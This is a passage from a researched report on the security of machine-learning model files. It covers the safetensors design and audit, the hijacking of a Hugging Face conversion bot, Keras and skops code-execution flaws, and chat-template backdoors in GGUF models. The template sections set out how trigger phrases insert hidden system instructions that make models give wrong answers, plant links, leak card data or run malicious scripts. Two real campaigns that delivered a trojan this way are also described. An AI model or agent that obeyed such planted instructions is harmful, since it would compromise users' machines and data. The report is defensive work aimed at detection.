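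These 96 bytes contain no function names. A pickle needs at least one to rebuild a tensor, but the safetensors loader has its own code for building a tensor from a type, a shape and some bytes. The type must be one of 20 codes, such as F32. Tensor names are free text, so an attacker could name a tensor after a function that runs system commands, but the loader would only use the name as a label.

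The offsets also make loading faster, since a program can go straight to the tensors it needs. Hugging Face says this cut the time to load BLOOM, a large language model, onto eight graphics processors from 10 minutes to 45 seconds.

The drawback is that a safetensors file can hold only tensors and short notes, so the code that defines the model has to come from somewhere else.

### What the loader rejects

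The loader checks that the header accounts for every byte of data before it returns any tensors. According to the source code in Hugging Face's *safetensors/tensor.rs*, it sorts the tensors by their offsets and checks that the first starts at 0 and each of the others starts exactly where the previous one ends. It also uses each tensor's shape and type to calculate how many bytes it should occupy, and compares the result with the offsets.

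Finally, the loader adds the lengths of the 8-byte start, the header and the data, and compares the total with the length of the file. In the example, the total is 8 + 64 + 24 = 96 bytes, so the loader would refuse the file if it had one extra byte at the end. It would also refuse a file whose second tensor started at offset 28, because that would leave a gap of four bytes.

The same check rejects files with overlapping tensors. One of the library's tests builds a file in which ten tensors all point to the same 16 bytes. Without the check, a small file could expand to fill a computer's memory. The loader also rejects any header longer than 100 million bytes.

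The safetensors documentation requires the header to begin with an opening brace, but the developers have left that check switched off in Hugging Face's library. This looks harmless, since JSON allows spaces before the brace, but another program that reads safetensors files might enforce the rule and reject a file that the library accepts.

### The 2023 audit

Safetensors appears to have had only one public security audit. The non-profit research group EleutherAI joined with Hugging Face and Stability AI, the company behind the Stable Diffusion image generator, to hire Trail of Bits for it. Kellas and colleagues write that independent audits support the format's security, but their two references are the report of this audit and the announcement of its results.

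Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023), in *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, describe a review by two consultants from 20 to 24 March 2023. They made ten findings, none of high severity. On 26 April Trail of Bits checked the repairs and counted nine of the ten as resolved:

| Finding | Severity | Hugging Face's response |
|---|---|---|
| The loader accepted extra data after the last tensor | Medium | Made the loader refuse such files |
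| Size calculations could overflow | Medium | Added checks |
| Too few tests used malicious input | Medium | Added tests |
| The code did not check requests for part of a tensor against its shape | Low | Added checks |
| The rules for the JSON header were unclear | Low | Improved the documentation |
| Most Python dependencies had no fixed version | Low | Set versions |
| The script for converting PyTorch files could run a payload | Undetermined | Added a warning and a confirmation step |
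| The loader accepted empty tensors | Informational | Banned them, then allowed them again because PyTorch produces them |
| Malformed JSON might crash the program while saving | Informational | Removed the unchecked step |
| Tensors could contain infinite or undefined values | Informational | Documented this |

The auditors emphasized the first finding most. An attacker could append a second file to a safetensors file to make a polyglot, a file that is valid in two formats. One program would load a harmless safetensors model, while another might read the same file as a Keras model with a backdoor. To demonstrate the flaw, the auditors made their PDF report also work as a ZIP archive containing four sample polyglots.

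Hugging Face now says its ban on unused bytes prevents polyglots. This claim may be slightly too strong, because the auditors described another way to make them, using the header-length bytes at the start of the file. They thought the limit on header size restricted this method only somewhat.

The unclear JSON rules could also cause two programs to load the same file as different models. If a header lists the same tensor name twice, Python's JSON reader keeps the last entry, while a popular Go reader keeps the first. The auditors found that Hugging Face's own library rejected such headers. The documentation now forbids them but warns that other programs may not comply.

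EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reported that the auditors found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. This is a fair summary of their findings on the code that reads safetensors files, but the announcement left out the conversion script, which the auditors called vulnerable to arbitrary code execution. They could not rate the severity of this vulnerability because they did not know whether Hugging Face ran the script on the hub.

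The audit is good evidence about the library's design, but it involved only five days' work and examined a version from March 2023. Hugging Face has since changed the code, for example to support numbers smaller than one byte. The library should still benefit from being small and from having a core written in Rust without any "unsafe" code, which turns off the language's protections against memory corruption. PyTorch's weights-only unpickler had a memory-corruption flaw as recently as 2026.

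The auditors also recommended replacing JSON with a simpler binary header and adding a signature and a version number so that programs could recognise the format reliably. The current format still has none of these.

### What the format leaves open

PyTorch's *Safetensors* makes a precise claim, that loading a safetensors file cannot run arbitrary code. The PyTorch Foundation (2026) announced the format's arrival among its projects under a headline about securing "AI Model Execution", which is much broader. A repository with safetensors weights can still attack a user in several ways:

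| Route | Closed by safetensors? |
|---|---|
| A payload in the weight file runs when a program reads it | Yes |
| The repository's custom Python code runs | No, if the user sets `trust_remote_code` |
| The configuration file directs the library to custom code | No |
| The chat template contains an attack | No |
| A program opens a pickle copy of the weights in the same repository | No |
| The loader finds no safetensors file and uses a pickle | No |
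| Someone converts a malicious pickle to safetensors | No, because the converter has to open the pickle first |

The format also reveals nothing about how the model behaves, because the weights of a model with a backdoor are ordinary numbers too.

Falling back to pickle is the easiest of these to overlook. EleutherAI explained in 2023 that Transformers would choose a safetensors file over a pickle if the safetensors library was installed. But if a repository has no safetensors file, the same line of code can load the pickle instead, and the uploader decides which files the repository has. PyTorch's restricted loader may then stop a payload, unless the program has turned it off. A program that calls the safetensors library's own loading function avoids the problem because that function cannot read pickles.

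### The flaw in the conversion service

Hugging Face set up a free service on the hub to convert existing models to safetensors. A user entered a repository's name, and the service downloaded the PyTorch file, loaded it, saved the weights in the new format, and sent the result to the repository's owner as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or ignore. The pull requests came from an official account called SFconvertbot. Anyone could ask for a conversion of any public repository, including someone else's.

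The conversion service used the script that had worried the auditors. On 21 February 2024, nine months after the final audit report, HiddenLayer published an attack on the service. *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* explains that the script still loaded PyTorch files without the weights-only option. The warning added after the audit appeared when a person ran the script from a command line, but the hosted service had no such step. A malicious model's payload could therefore run on the service during conversion.

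HiddenLayer tested some parts of the attack on the real service and others on a copy:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Run code in the conversion service | HiddenLayer did this on the live service, which then contacted an outside server |
| Steal the bot's access token | HiddenLayer saw in the code where the token was, but did not take it |
| Stay in the service and alter later conversions | HiddenLayer changed a function in its own imitation of the service, and the change survived a refresh |

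The second step would have been the most damaging. With the token, an attacker could have sent pull requests to any repository on the hub under the name of a trusted Hugging Face account. An owner would probably have accepted what looked like a security improvement. The attacker could have offered different weights, and a reader cannot tell from the numbers what has changed. If a user had asked a compromised service to convert a private repository, the attacker could also have stolen that user's token.

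The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then. HiddenLayer found that, among the ten most downloaded models from Google and the ten most downloaded from Microsoft, those that had accepted a change from the bot had a total of 16.3 million downloads in the previous month. It found no sign that anyone had tampered with the Google model it examined, and it reported no attack by anyone else. The download figure therefore indicates how far an attack could have spread, not how many people were at risk from altered models.

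HiddenLayer says it warned Hugging Face before publishing, so that the company could shut the service down or protect it, but it does not describe a fix. Casey and colleagues noticed 131 conversions on a single day, 27 March 2024, and hypothesized that Hugging Face had just released a repaired version, though they say they found no concrete evidence for the cause. A repair is likely, given the publicity and the continued use of the service, but neither source shows what Hugging Face changed.

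The auditors had already suggested turning on the weights-only option or removing the script, but Hugging Face instead followed their short-term advice to add a warning. A converter that runs PyTorch 2.6 or later now uses the restricted loader by default. It would also be sensible to convert each model in a fresh, isolated environment and keep the bot's token outside it. HiddenLayer similarly says that a sandbox is a good start but that untrusted code should not run in the same application as an important public service.

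Anyone who converts a stranger's pickle file on their own computer faces the same danger on a smaller scale. The resulting safetensors file is safe to load, but any malicious code in the pickle may already have run during the conversion.

### How many repositories use each format

Kellas and colleagues measured the formats of popular models on Hugging Face at ten points between January 2023 and March 2025. They included every repository with at least 1,000 downloads a month, which came to 2,296 at the first point and 16,661 at the last.

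In March 2025, 44.9% of these repositories contained at least one pickle file, and 21% stored their models only in pickle. (The paper also gives a count of 4,553 pickle-only repositories, which would be 27% of the final sample but may include repositories from earlier measurements.) The pickle-only repositories were downloaded more than 400 million times a month. They included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models and more than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel.

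Repositories that offered both pickle and safetensors drew another 1.7 billion monthly downloads. Kellas and colleagues add the two groups together and report over 2.1 billion monthly downloads for repositories with pickle models. That total is correct, but it is a poor measure of how often people open a pickle, because an up-to-date copy of Transformers would normally choose the safetensors file when a repository has both. The 400 million downloads from pickle-only repositories are a better guide to how often users have no choice of format.

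The weights-only unpickler can usually help even with those downloads. Roughly a fifth of them come from repositories that Kellas and colleagues found it would reject. Users of these models are the worst protected, because they have neither a safe format nor a restricted loader that works without changes.

The percentages are somewhat rough because the researchers identified formats by file extension. They counted every .bin file as pickle, although some programs use that extension for other data. They also put .ckpt files in the "other" category, and many of those are PyTorch pickles.

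Casey and colleagues instead followed 1,032 older repositories that existed before safetensors came out in September 2022 and whose owners had updated them in 2024. The first two adopted the format within six days, but the same person made both changes and had also worked on safetensors. Adoption picked up in 2023, though PyTorch's pickle-based format remained the most common in every year through 2024, which is unsurprising in a sample that excludes all newer models.

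In these older repositories, the switch to safetensors depended almost entirely on the conversion service that HiddenLayer had been able to hijack. Of the 418 commits that added safetensors files, 95.7% accepted a pull request from the service's bot.

By August 2024, the bot had opened pull requests in 35,094 repositories across the hub. Owners had merged 13.9% of the requests and left 83.5% open. The share merged rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024. Hugging Face's staff merged 93% of the requests in their repositories. An open request does not necessarily mean the owner distrusts the format, since a stranger may have asked for the conversion and the owner may have stopped looking at the repository years ago.

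Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) reports that by April 2026 safetensors was the default format for distributing models on the hub, and that "tens of thousands of models" used it. That phrase is probably loose and not a count. Taken literally, it would mean fewer than 100,000 models, under 4% of the hub's roughly 2.5 million, yet the bot alone had offered conversions to 35,000 repositories two years earlier. Hugging Face gave no percentage, so the figures from March 2025 remain the best available measure, though they likely understate the format's present use.

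### Why pickle remains

Old files account for much of the continued presence of unsafe formats. Casey and colleagues found that 98.7% of the repositories that used the conversion tool kept their PyTorch files afterwards. This helps people whose software cannot read safetensors, and Meta also kept PyTorch files for Llama 3.1. But a conversion therefore usually adds a safe file without removing the unsafe one. Deleting the old copy would protect users whose programs still load it, but would break some of those programs.

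Some libraries cannot switch to safetensors easily because they save whole Python objects. A flair model, for example, is an object that contains settings and vocabularies as well as tensors. To switch, flair's developers would have to save the tensors separately, store everything else in another format, and write code to reassemble the model. They would also need to keep the old loading code for models already published.

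Even a model made only of tensors can be hard to convert to safetensors. Some models use the same weights in two places, for example to read words in and to write them out. Safetensors does not allow two tensors to share bytes, so a converter must either store the weights twice or store them once and rely on the library to restore the link. Casey and colleagues found a discussion in which Hugging Face's developers wanted extra checks on converted models, partly for this reason.

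Fine-tuning can add pickle files to models that were released without any. Kellas and colleagues note that Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 all came out in safetensors. When other people trained these models further and uploaded the results, some included a pickle file of the training settings. The Transformers library saves this file, `training_args.bin`, automatically, so anyone who uploads the whole output folder uploads it too.

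These leftovers probably inflate the 44.9% figure, because a repository with safetensors weights and a `training_args.bin` counts as containing pickle. They are still a plausible place for an attacker to put a payload, since users are used to seeing the file. Uploaders could leave the file out without affecting most users, and Transformers could save the settings as JSON.

PyTorch could make the largest difference, because its standard save function still writes pickles. Hugging Face says it is working with the PyTorch team so that PyTorch may use safetensors as a way of saving models. If that became the default, most new models made only of tensors would avoid pickle without their authors having to do anything. The old files would stay on the hub, and Kellas and colleagues expect pickle to remain a risk there for the next few years.

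## Attacks through GGUF, Keras and chat templates

Attackers can also exploit model formats that don't use pickle. Keras describes models in JSON and has a safe mode setting, but in 2025 researchers found three ways to bypass safe mode. Up-to-date software can load a GGUF file without running the uploader's code, but in November 2026 two Hugging Face accounts used GGUF models to show malicious commands to users and coding agents.

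### Lambda layers and safe mode

Most layers in a Keras model perform standard calculations whose code is already in the library, but a Lambda layer runs a Python function written by the model's author. It suits small steps, such as halving every number, that do not justify a new class. When the author saves the model, Keras can store the function with it as bytecode, the compiled form of Python code, so anyone who loads the model also gets the function, whatever it does.

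The current Keras format, `.keras`, is a ZIP archive. Its main file, `config.json`, lists the model's layers and their settings. Safe mode, added in version 2.13 and on by default, stops Keras from loading Lambda layers that contain stored bytecode. If the user turns it off, the bytecode can run as soon as the model loads.

JSON can't run code by itself, but the entries in `config.json` name Python classes, and Keras has to find each class and create an object from it. The GLOBAL and REDUCE opcodes do much the same in a pickle. Digregorio and colleagues argue that the safety of such a format depends on the checks a library makes while turning names into objects. They examined those checks in Keras and in skops, the format for scikit-learn models, and found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a malicious file run arbitrary code.

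### Six flaws in Keras and skops

Two of the Keras flaws let model files call functions that Keras should have blocked. Keras accepted ordinary Python functions where it expected layers, so a file could name a function that starts other programs. The maintainers responded with an allowlist of modules, most of them Keras's own. But Keras contains functions that an attacker can misuse, and Digregorio and colleagues used some of them to switch off safe mode and then load a model. JFrog had independently reported part of this problem, so the six flaws have seven CVE numbers.

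Skops lets users list any types in a file that it does not already trust, then decide whether to approve them. For two kinds of entry, skops checked one field but acted on another, so the list could show a harmless type while the loader reached a dangerous function. Picklescan and PyTorch had also interpreted files differently from each other, but in skops the mismatch was within one library.

The remaining two flaws involved older formats. Keras still opens models in HDF5, its previous format, but it ignored safe mode for these files without warning, so an attacker needed only an ordinary Lambda layer with a payload. The skops feature that prepares a model's description page used joblib, which relies on pickle, to load files that were not ZIP archives.

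| Flaw | CVE number | Severity | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras accepted outside functions as layers | CVE-2025-1550 | 7.3 | Allowlist of modules, in version 3.9 |
| Keras's own functions could turn safe mode off | CVE-2025-8747, CVE-2025-9906 | 8.6 | Stricter check of each imported object, plus a denylist |
| Keras ignored safe mode for HDF5 files | CVE-2025-9905 | 7.3 | Safe mode extended to HDF5, in version 3.11.3 |
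| skops did not check which method an entry used | CVE-2025-54413 | 8.7 | Method names added to the user's list, in version 0.12.0 |
| skops ignored the module that an entry named | CVE-2025-54412 | 8.7 | Only the expected module accepted, in version 0.12.0 |
| skops switched to joblib without asking | CVE-2025-54886 | 8.4 | User's permission required, in version 0.13.0 |

The skops maintainers worked with the researchers on the fixes. Google's security team, which coordinates reports about Keras, marked the HDF5 flaw "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". It wrote that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary" and conceded that the name might be poor. It also said it did not speak for the Keras developers, who fixed the flaw when the researchers contacted them directly.

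Google's team added that a truly safe mode was not really possible in Python, because loading an untrusted model is like running untrusted code. This is fair for formats that rebuild whole Python objects, but not for all model files, since the safetensors library can load weights without running any code from the uploader. Digregorio and colleagues similarly conclude that the more a format can express, the more an attacker can do with it. They give ONNX as a safer design because it limits a model to predefined operations, though this makes it much less useful for training.

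Fixes also reach users slowly. After Keras 3.9.0 came out, versions from 2023 still had many more downloads than most newer releases. This suggests that many machines still lack the fixes, though Digregorio and colleagues do not treat it as rigorous proof.

The hub's scanners did not reliably make up for this. Guardian caught the first Keras flaw after Protect AI added a rule for it. Guardian had marked a harmless Lambda layer as suspicious, but it found no issue in a `.keras` file whose Lambda layer opened a command line. JFrog's scanner caught that file.

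### The layout of a GGUF file

GGUF is the format that llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models, reads. As NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* explains, a GGUF file holds roughly what a safetensors repository spreads over several files. The parts come in this order:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Header | A marker that identifies the format, its version, and the number of tensors and metadata entries |
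| Metadata | The model's settings, its tokenizer and its chat template |
| Tensor table | The shape, number type and position of each tensor |
| Weights | The numbers themselves, after some padding |

A program that loads the file reads the numbers at the positions listed in the tensor table. Suppose the weights start at byte 2,048 and the last tensor ends 12,288 bytes later, at byte 14,336. If the file is 20,000 bytes long, the final 5,664 bytes belong to no tensor, and the program never reads them. The model works normally, and according to Düzgün, no program for running GGUF models warns about the extra data.

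An attacker can put a whole Windows program in this unread space, but it does nothing there. The attacker still needs a way to extract the program from the model file and run it.

Loading a GGUF file can be dangerous if the loader has a bug. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) describes a flaw, now fixed, in llama.cpp's GGUF reader that let a file make the program read or write outside its allotted memory. Another flaw, in llama-cpp-python before version 0.2.72, let a chat template run Python code when a user loaded the model. JFrog calls this the only publicly known case of a GGUF template doing so. Both are ordinary software bugs, and users can protect themselves by updating.

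### What a chat template can add

Updating does not protect them from a template that only adds words. Suppose an application gives a model the system message "Be brief" and the user asks for the capital of Peru. A system message contains standing instructions, and developers train models to give it priority. The template puts a marker before each message to show whose it is, then adds a marker that opens the model's reply. The model receives the result as one piece of text and continues it.

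Many templates are more complicated because models can also use tools, read images or reason before answering. Authors therefore write templates in Jinja2, a small programming language with conditions and loops. The template runs before every reply and can add any text its author likes, including a new system message. The user never sees the addition because the chat window shows only the user's messages and the model's answers.

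Safetensors models have the same weakness. Their templates are in a separate file, usually `tokenizer_config.json` or `chat_template.jinja`.

*LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025), from the security firm Pillar Security, demonstrates an attack through a chat template. Fogel changed the template of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, so that the model added a malicious script to the web pages it wrote. The model behaved as usual for other requests, such as jokes.

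Fogel also found that Hugging Face displayed only the template from the first GGUF file in a repository. Repositories often offer the same model at several levels of compression, each in its own file. An attacker could put a clean template in the first file and a malicious one in the others, and a user who checked the template on the website would not see the malicious one.

Fogel told Hugging Face about this on 6 June 2025. A week later the company replied that the issue was how its site displayed templates, not a vulnerability. It planned no immediate change but said it would consider the issue in future designs. LM Studio, a program for finding and running local models, answered that users were responsible for reviewing and downloading trusted models.

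Pillar Security sells a product that detects malicious GGUF files, so it gains from presenting the replies as a gap in protection. Still, LM Studio's answer is hard to defend, because users could not reasonably review templates that its model search did not display and the program loaded automatically.

### Tests on 18 models

The Phi demonstration involved one model. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested the method on 18 models from seven families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Their altered template gives the model exactly the same text as the original unless the user's latest message contains a trigger phrase, so ordinary use doesn't reveal the change. When the phrase appears, the template puts a hidden system instruction in front of the usual text.

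In one test, the hidden instruction was for the model to give plausible but wrong answers. In another, it was to include the attackers' link openly, in a hidden comment or in encoded form. The trigger phrases were requests a user might naturally make, such as for a precise answer.

| Result, averaged across the models | Normal conditions | Altered template and trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Correct factual answers | 89.6% | 14.8% |
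| Visible link in the answer | 0% | About 90% |
| Link in a hidden comment | 0% | 81% |
| Encoded link | 0% | 67% |

The attack's effect varied by model. With the trigger present, the smallest Llama model answered 19.2% of the questions correctly, the largest 0.2%, and Qwen3-4B 67.6%. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that follow instructions more faithfully are easier to exploit, though they have not shown a causal link. When they repeated the tests on three models using four different programs to run them, the attack's success rate changed by less than five percentage points on average.

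Developers train models to follow system messages, so it is unsurprising that these models followed the instruction once it reached them. The study's main contribution is to show that an attacker can reliably deliver such a message without changing the weights or having access to the victim's computer.

The researchers also tested agents, which can do more damage because they act on what they read. A browsing agent sent a customer's card details to the researchers' own server in all four trials with the trigger and in none of the three without it. The customer and the shop were fictitious. A coding agent inserted a malicious script into a web application when the user asked for a production-ready version. The researchers ran this test five times with the trigger and five times without it, and the script never appeared in the runs without the trigger.

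Larger tests gave less consistent results. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, the altered template succeeded in 68.9% of cases with GPT-OSS-20B, 60.9% with Mistral-8B and 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. Qwen often kept working on the user's task or ran out of room for its reasoning before it acted.

On a second benchmark, one defence reduced the attack's success rate against Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 36.2%, although Fogel and colleagues say the attack bypassed every defence they tested. That defence also left the agent unable to complete any legitimate task, so nobody would use it. The other defences barely changed the rate, because they look for malicious text in emails, web pages or tool descriptions, and the template's text does not come from any of these.

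### Two campaigns on Hugging Face

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün's project, Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for such attacks. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF models. Düzgün found five malicious GGUF repositories from two accounts, with 2,428 total downloads by the next day.

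| Account | Repositories | Downloads by 27 November | What had to happen for an infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | 2 | 1,946 | The user copies a command from the model's reply and runs it |
| timdedid | 3 | 482 | An agent with access to a command line obeys a hidden instruction |

**Mir2k** advertised its models as "uncensored", meaning they would answer requests the original models refuse. It uploaded them on 22 and 24 November with a Windows trojan after the last tensor but with clean templates. On 26 November it replaced the templates with ones that added a system message telling the model to begin every answer with a command. If the user ran that command, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it.

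The trojan, called ollie, could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, take pictures with the webcam and give the attacker control of the computer. It also targeted cryptocurrency wallets and mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle.

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) points out that people who downloaded the models before 26 November got the trojan but not the template that would help start it. They probably account for many of the 1,946 downloads, because Düzgün took the count only a day after the template changed. Anyone who had pinned an earlier commit would also have kept the clean template.

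The three **timdedid** repositories held identical copies of a small Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, and their files contained no program. When a user's message contained "What is", the chat template added a fake system directive telling an agent to download a script and run it secretly. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown. The attack may also have failed often. In the AgentDojo test, a much larger Qwen model followed the hidden instruction less than a fifth of the time, although that test used different tasks and wording.

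Loading one of the five models did not infect the user's computer. The Russian-language report *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) explains that even chatting with a Mir2k model was harmless unless the user ran the command. The download counts do not show whether anyone ran it or gave a timdedid model command-line access.

The campaigns show that criminals have adopted a method Fogel demonstrated 16 months earlier, but not that the method is common. Five repositories among 226,310 is about one in 45,000, and one person may have made all of an account's uploads. A separate scan, *Canary*, reports 24 malicious templates in about 185,000 GGUF models. The difference may come from the definition of "malicious", because Canary's auditing tool, described in PyPI's *c4nary*, also looks for templates that try to run code. Some of the 24 may therefore be attempts that current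 software would block.

### Scanner verdicts and removal

ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert about the five models while they were online. Fogel and colleagues also saw no alerts when they uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face. A screenshot they took of one before removing the models shows a completed scan with no warnings.

The scanners probably missed these attacks for several reasons. GGUF contains no pickle for Picklescan to read. VirusTotal recognises only files it has received before. One Mir2k model has nine billion parameters, so its file was probably larger than the 2 GB limit that a forum user gave for ClamAV. In the other, the attacker compressed the trojan, which removed the patterns that antivirus programs use to detect it. None of these tools checked for malicious instructions in ordinary language.

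Hugging Face removed the models quickly once the findings were public. They were online on 27 November, and Faisal reported their removal the next day. According to 黃, in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, the models had been downloaded 2,807 times by the time all five were gone. Their removal did not delete the copies people already had.

Another copy remained on Ollama, a program and library for running models locally. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found it there on 29 November with 173 downloads. Its hash matched one of the malicious files Düzgün listed. Ollama could have found this copy by comparing its files' hashes with published ones, without judging the template.

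### What a scanner would have to check

Hidden data at the end of a GGUF file is easy to find. A scanner can calculate where the last tensor ends and compare this with the file's length, allowing for a little padding. Compressing the trojan does not help the attacker, because the scanner only has to detect that extra data exists. Düzgün's free tool, GGUF Radar, makes this check and can write a clean copy with the same weights. The check needs only the beginning and end of a file, so a hub could use it without reading 2.56 petabytes of GGUF weights.

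Programs such as llama.cpp could also refuse files with unexplained data at the end, as safetensors does. Other hiding places would remain, including two that Düzgün reproduced in a lab. Researchers also showed in 2021 that malware can fit inside the weights. But wherever the malware is hidden, something still has to extract and start it, so the template matters more than the hiding place.

Fogel and colleagues suggest looking for templates that go through the messages, test the user's words for a particular phrase, and then add a system instruction. This check would have caught both of the altered files they examined. It might miss Mir2k's templates, which needed no trigger phrase because they told the model to print the command in every answer. A scanner could catch those by running the template on a sample conversation and looking for text that was not in the messages. That test would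 miss a rare trigger, though a sample question beginning "What is" would have exposed timdedid.

Added text alone doesn't show that a template is malicious. Legitimate templates may also add a default system message, instructions for using tools or a company's safety rules. A scanner could compare each template with the original developer's version, but Fogel and colleagues warn that this would flag every legitimate change. Attackers can also encode the trigger or spread the logic across several parts of the template.

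An import is much easier to judge than an instruction in a chat template, because it has an exact name and the function behind that name does the same thing in every file. An instruction can be worded in any way and in any language. Mir2k's was in French, so a list of suspicious English phrases would have missed it. An instruction's effect also depends on the model that reads it and the tools that the model can use. "Run this script before answering" may be reasonable in a template for a coding agent, and only the script's contents would show if it wasn't. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time*, a review of GGUF templates, therefore starts with the question of what a poisoned template would do.

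As with model scanners, false alarms would outnumber real finds. A scanner that wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the 572,184 templates in Malspark's scan would raise about 570 false alarms to find five malicious models.

However, most templates are copies of one another. Fogel and colleagues counted 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 but only 3,130 distinct templates. Reading them all would take about 520 hours at ten minutes each. The hub could then keep an allowlist of approved templates and mark any other as unreviewed. Pillar Security had counted around 2,600 in January, so if the two counts are comparable, about six new ones appear each day. A small team could keep up with that, and an attacker's template would have to go through the same review.

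Until a hub does this, users of llama.cpp's server can override the file's template with one they have read. People who run agents can also require their own approval before any command runs, which would give them a chance to stop timdedid's script.

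## What developers believe about loading models safely

Most of the protections described so far depend on a person to choose a setting, read a warning or approve a command. Two studies of online discussions and one survey give some idea of how people think about these decisions. The clearest result comes from the survey, in which people felt much more comfortable loading a shared model when the code turned on a setting with "safe" in its name. Researchers did not observe anyone responding to a real warning in any of the three studies.

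### What people write about trust_remote_code

For their study of custom code, Siddiq and colleagues searched GitHub, Stack Overflow and the Hugging Face and PyTorch Hub forums for `trust_remote_code` and `trust_repo`, PyTorch Hub's version of the option. GitHub alone returned more than 13,000 issues and 4,000 pull requests, so the researchers kept only those with one of the two terms in the title. Two of them then checked the results by hand and removed posts where the term appeared only in code.

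This left 612 discussions: 297 GitHub pull requests, 222 GitHub issues, 39 Hugging Face discussions, 27 GitHub discussions and 27 Stack Overflow posts. None of the 23 posts from PyTorch Hub's forum was relevant.

The two researchers agreed only moderately about which posts to include, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. If each had kept half of the posts, a kappa of 0.50 would mean that they agreed on 75% of all the posts. A senior colleague settled the disagreements. The team then labelled the posts together and reported no separate figure for how consistent the labels were.

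They sorted the discussions into six categories:

| Category | What developers wrote about |
|---|---|
| Compatibility | Models that fail to load because another tool does not pass the option on, a hosting service forbids it or a library version does not match |
| Avoiding remote code | Refusing to turn the option on, or looking for a way around it |
| Official support | Wanting the model's code in the main library, and complaints about changes that break existing projects |
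| Misconceptions | Wrong ideas about what the option does |
| Security and trust | Fear of malicious code, and uncertainty about which files run |
| Usability and documentation | Unclear error messages, and not knowing where to set the option |

About 85% of the sample consists of GitHub issues and pull requests, so it mostly represents people who write or maintain software. Many of the pull requests probably just add the option to another tool. Someone who copies `trust_remote_code=True` from a model page and sees the model load has no reason to post anything. The categories are therefore a good list of the problems people run into, but their sizes would be weak evidence of how common each belief is among users.

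The misconceptions matter most for security. Some developers thought the option only let the library read metadata. Others assumed that it worked the same way for every model and library. A third group confused it with pinning a revision. A developer who thinks that pinning a revision also grants trust will get an error and lose some time, but one who thinks that granting trust also fixes the version will run whatever code the owner uploads next.

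Developers often don't pin the files they download to a fixed revision. In the load-time code on Hugging Face, the code checker Bandit found 3,803 places where a program downloaded files from the hub without pinning them. The developers may have misunderstood the revision option, or they may have known about pinning and not bothered.

Some developers refused to turn the option on because company policy or the rules of a leaderboard, a public ranking of models, did not allow it. They often copied the repository, edited the model's files by hand or changed the library itself. These workarounds are safer only if the developers read the code first. Otherwise they run the same code without having to turn on the option, which was meant to make them think about the risk. Other developers asked for a model's code to be moved into the official library, which is a better approach because the library's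 maintainers would then review the code.

### Why people convert to safetensors and why they hesitate

Casey and colleagues did a similar analysis for safetensors. They found 268 Stack Overflow posts, 4,174 closed GitHub pull requests and 24 discussions on the page of Hugging Face's conversion service. They ranked the posts and pull requests by how closely the wording matched the phrase "model serialization safetensors", took the top 159 posts and 352 pull requests, and removed the irrelevant ones. They ended up with 418 discussions, coincidentally the same as the number of safetensors commits they found.

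The researchers chose sample sizes of 159 and 352 because these should give a 5% margin of error. That margin applies only to random samples, and these came from the top of a ranked list. The ranking also placed posts that mention serialization higher, which may make developers look more interested in the subject than they are. Two of the researchers, with one or two years of software engineering experience, labelled the discussions with a kappa of 0.88. This is much higher than the 0.50 in the other study, but the labelling tasks were different.

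The discussions fell into five themes. Developers asked how to load, save and convert safetensors files, reported errors, added support for the format to other software, asked about particular models, and compared safe formats with unsafe ones.

Developers were drawn to safetensors mainly by security and speed. One expected industry to move to the format because pickle is dangerous. Another wrote that the point was "not so much" precaution, because the files also loaded much faster. Casey and colleagues conclude in one place that developers are aware of the threat and concerned about it, and in another that those outside Hugging Face do not seem very concerned. Both may be true of different people, and a handful of comments is too few to tell which group is larger.

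Model owners worried mainly that a converted model would no longer work properly. To find out why owners left so many of the conversion service's pull requests open, the researchers looked for requests with at least two comments from people, and found only 27 among more than 43,000. In these, owners wanted to test the converted file before accepting it. In some cases, they or others had seen converted files crash on loading, models perform worse, and a refined model give the same output as the unrefined one.

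Saving a tensor in safetensors only copies its numbers into a different layout, so the format itself is unlikely to be damaging the weights, although Casey and colleagues suggest that it may be. The converter could have mishandled weights that a model uses in two places, or a program could have loaded the wrong file. An owner cannot easily tell these causes apart, so testing first is sensible. Hugging Face's developers confirmed that their tool checked inference (running the model) but did not compare hidden states (the intermediate values inside the network).

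The researchers also see the unmerged requests as a possible sign of distrust, but fewer than one in a thousand led to a conversation that could show this.

A few people did not see why safetensors was needed. Hugging Face's developers answered one of them by describing an attacker who steals a company's login and changes the weight files that its users download. This example shows why pickle is dangerous but could mislead readers, since safetensors would not stop the attacker from changing how the model behaves.

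### How people read a setting called "safe"

The survey by Digregorio and colleagues is better evidence about beliefs, because everyone answered the same questions whether or not they had run into a problem. The researchers recruited participants on social media and by contacting professionals in universities and industry. They did not tell participants that the survey was about security, because knowing this could have made people more cautious.

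Sixty-two people completed the survey, and the analysis covers the 53 who had loaded or shared models before. Of these, 33 worked mainly in machine learning or AI, nine in cybersecurity and 11 in related fields. On average they rated their knowledge of machine learning at 3.47 out of 5.

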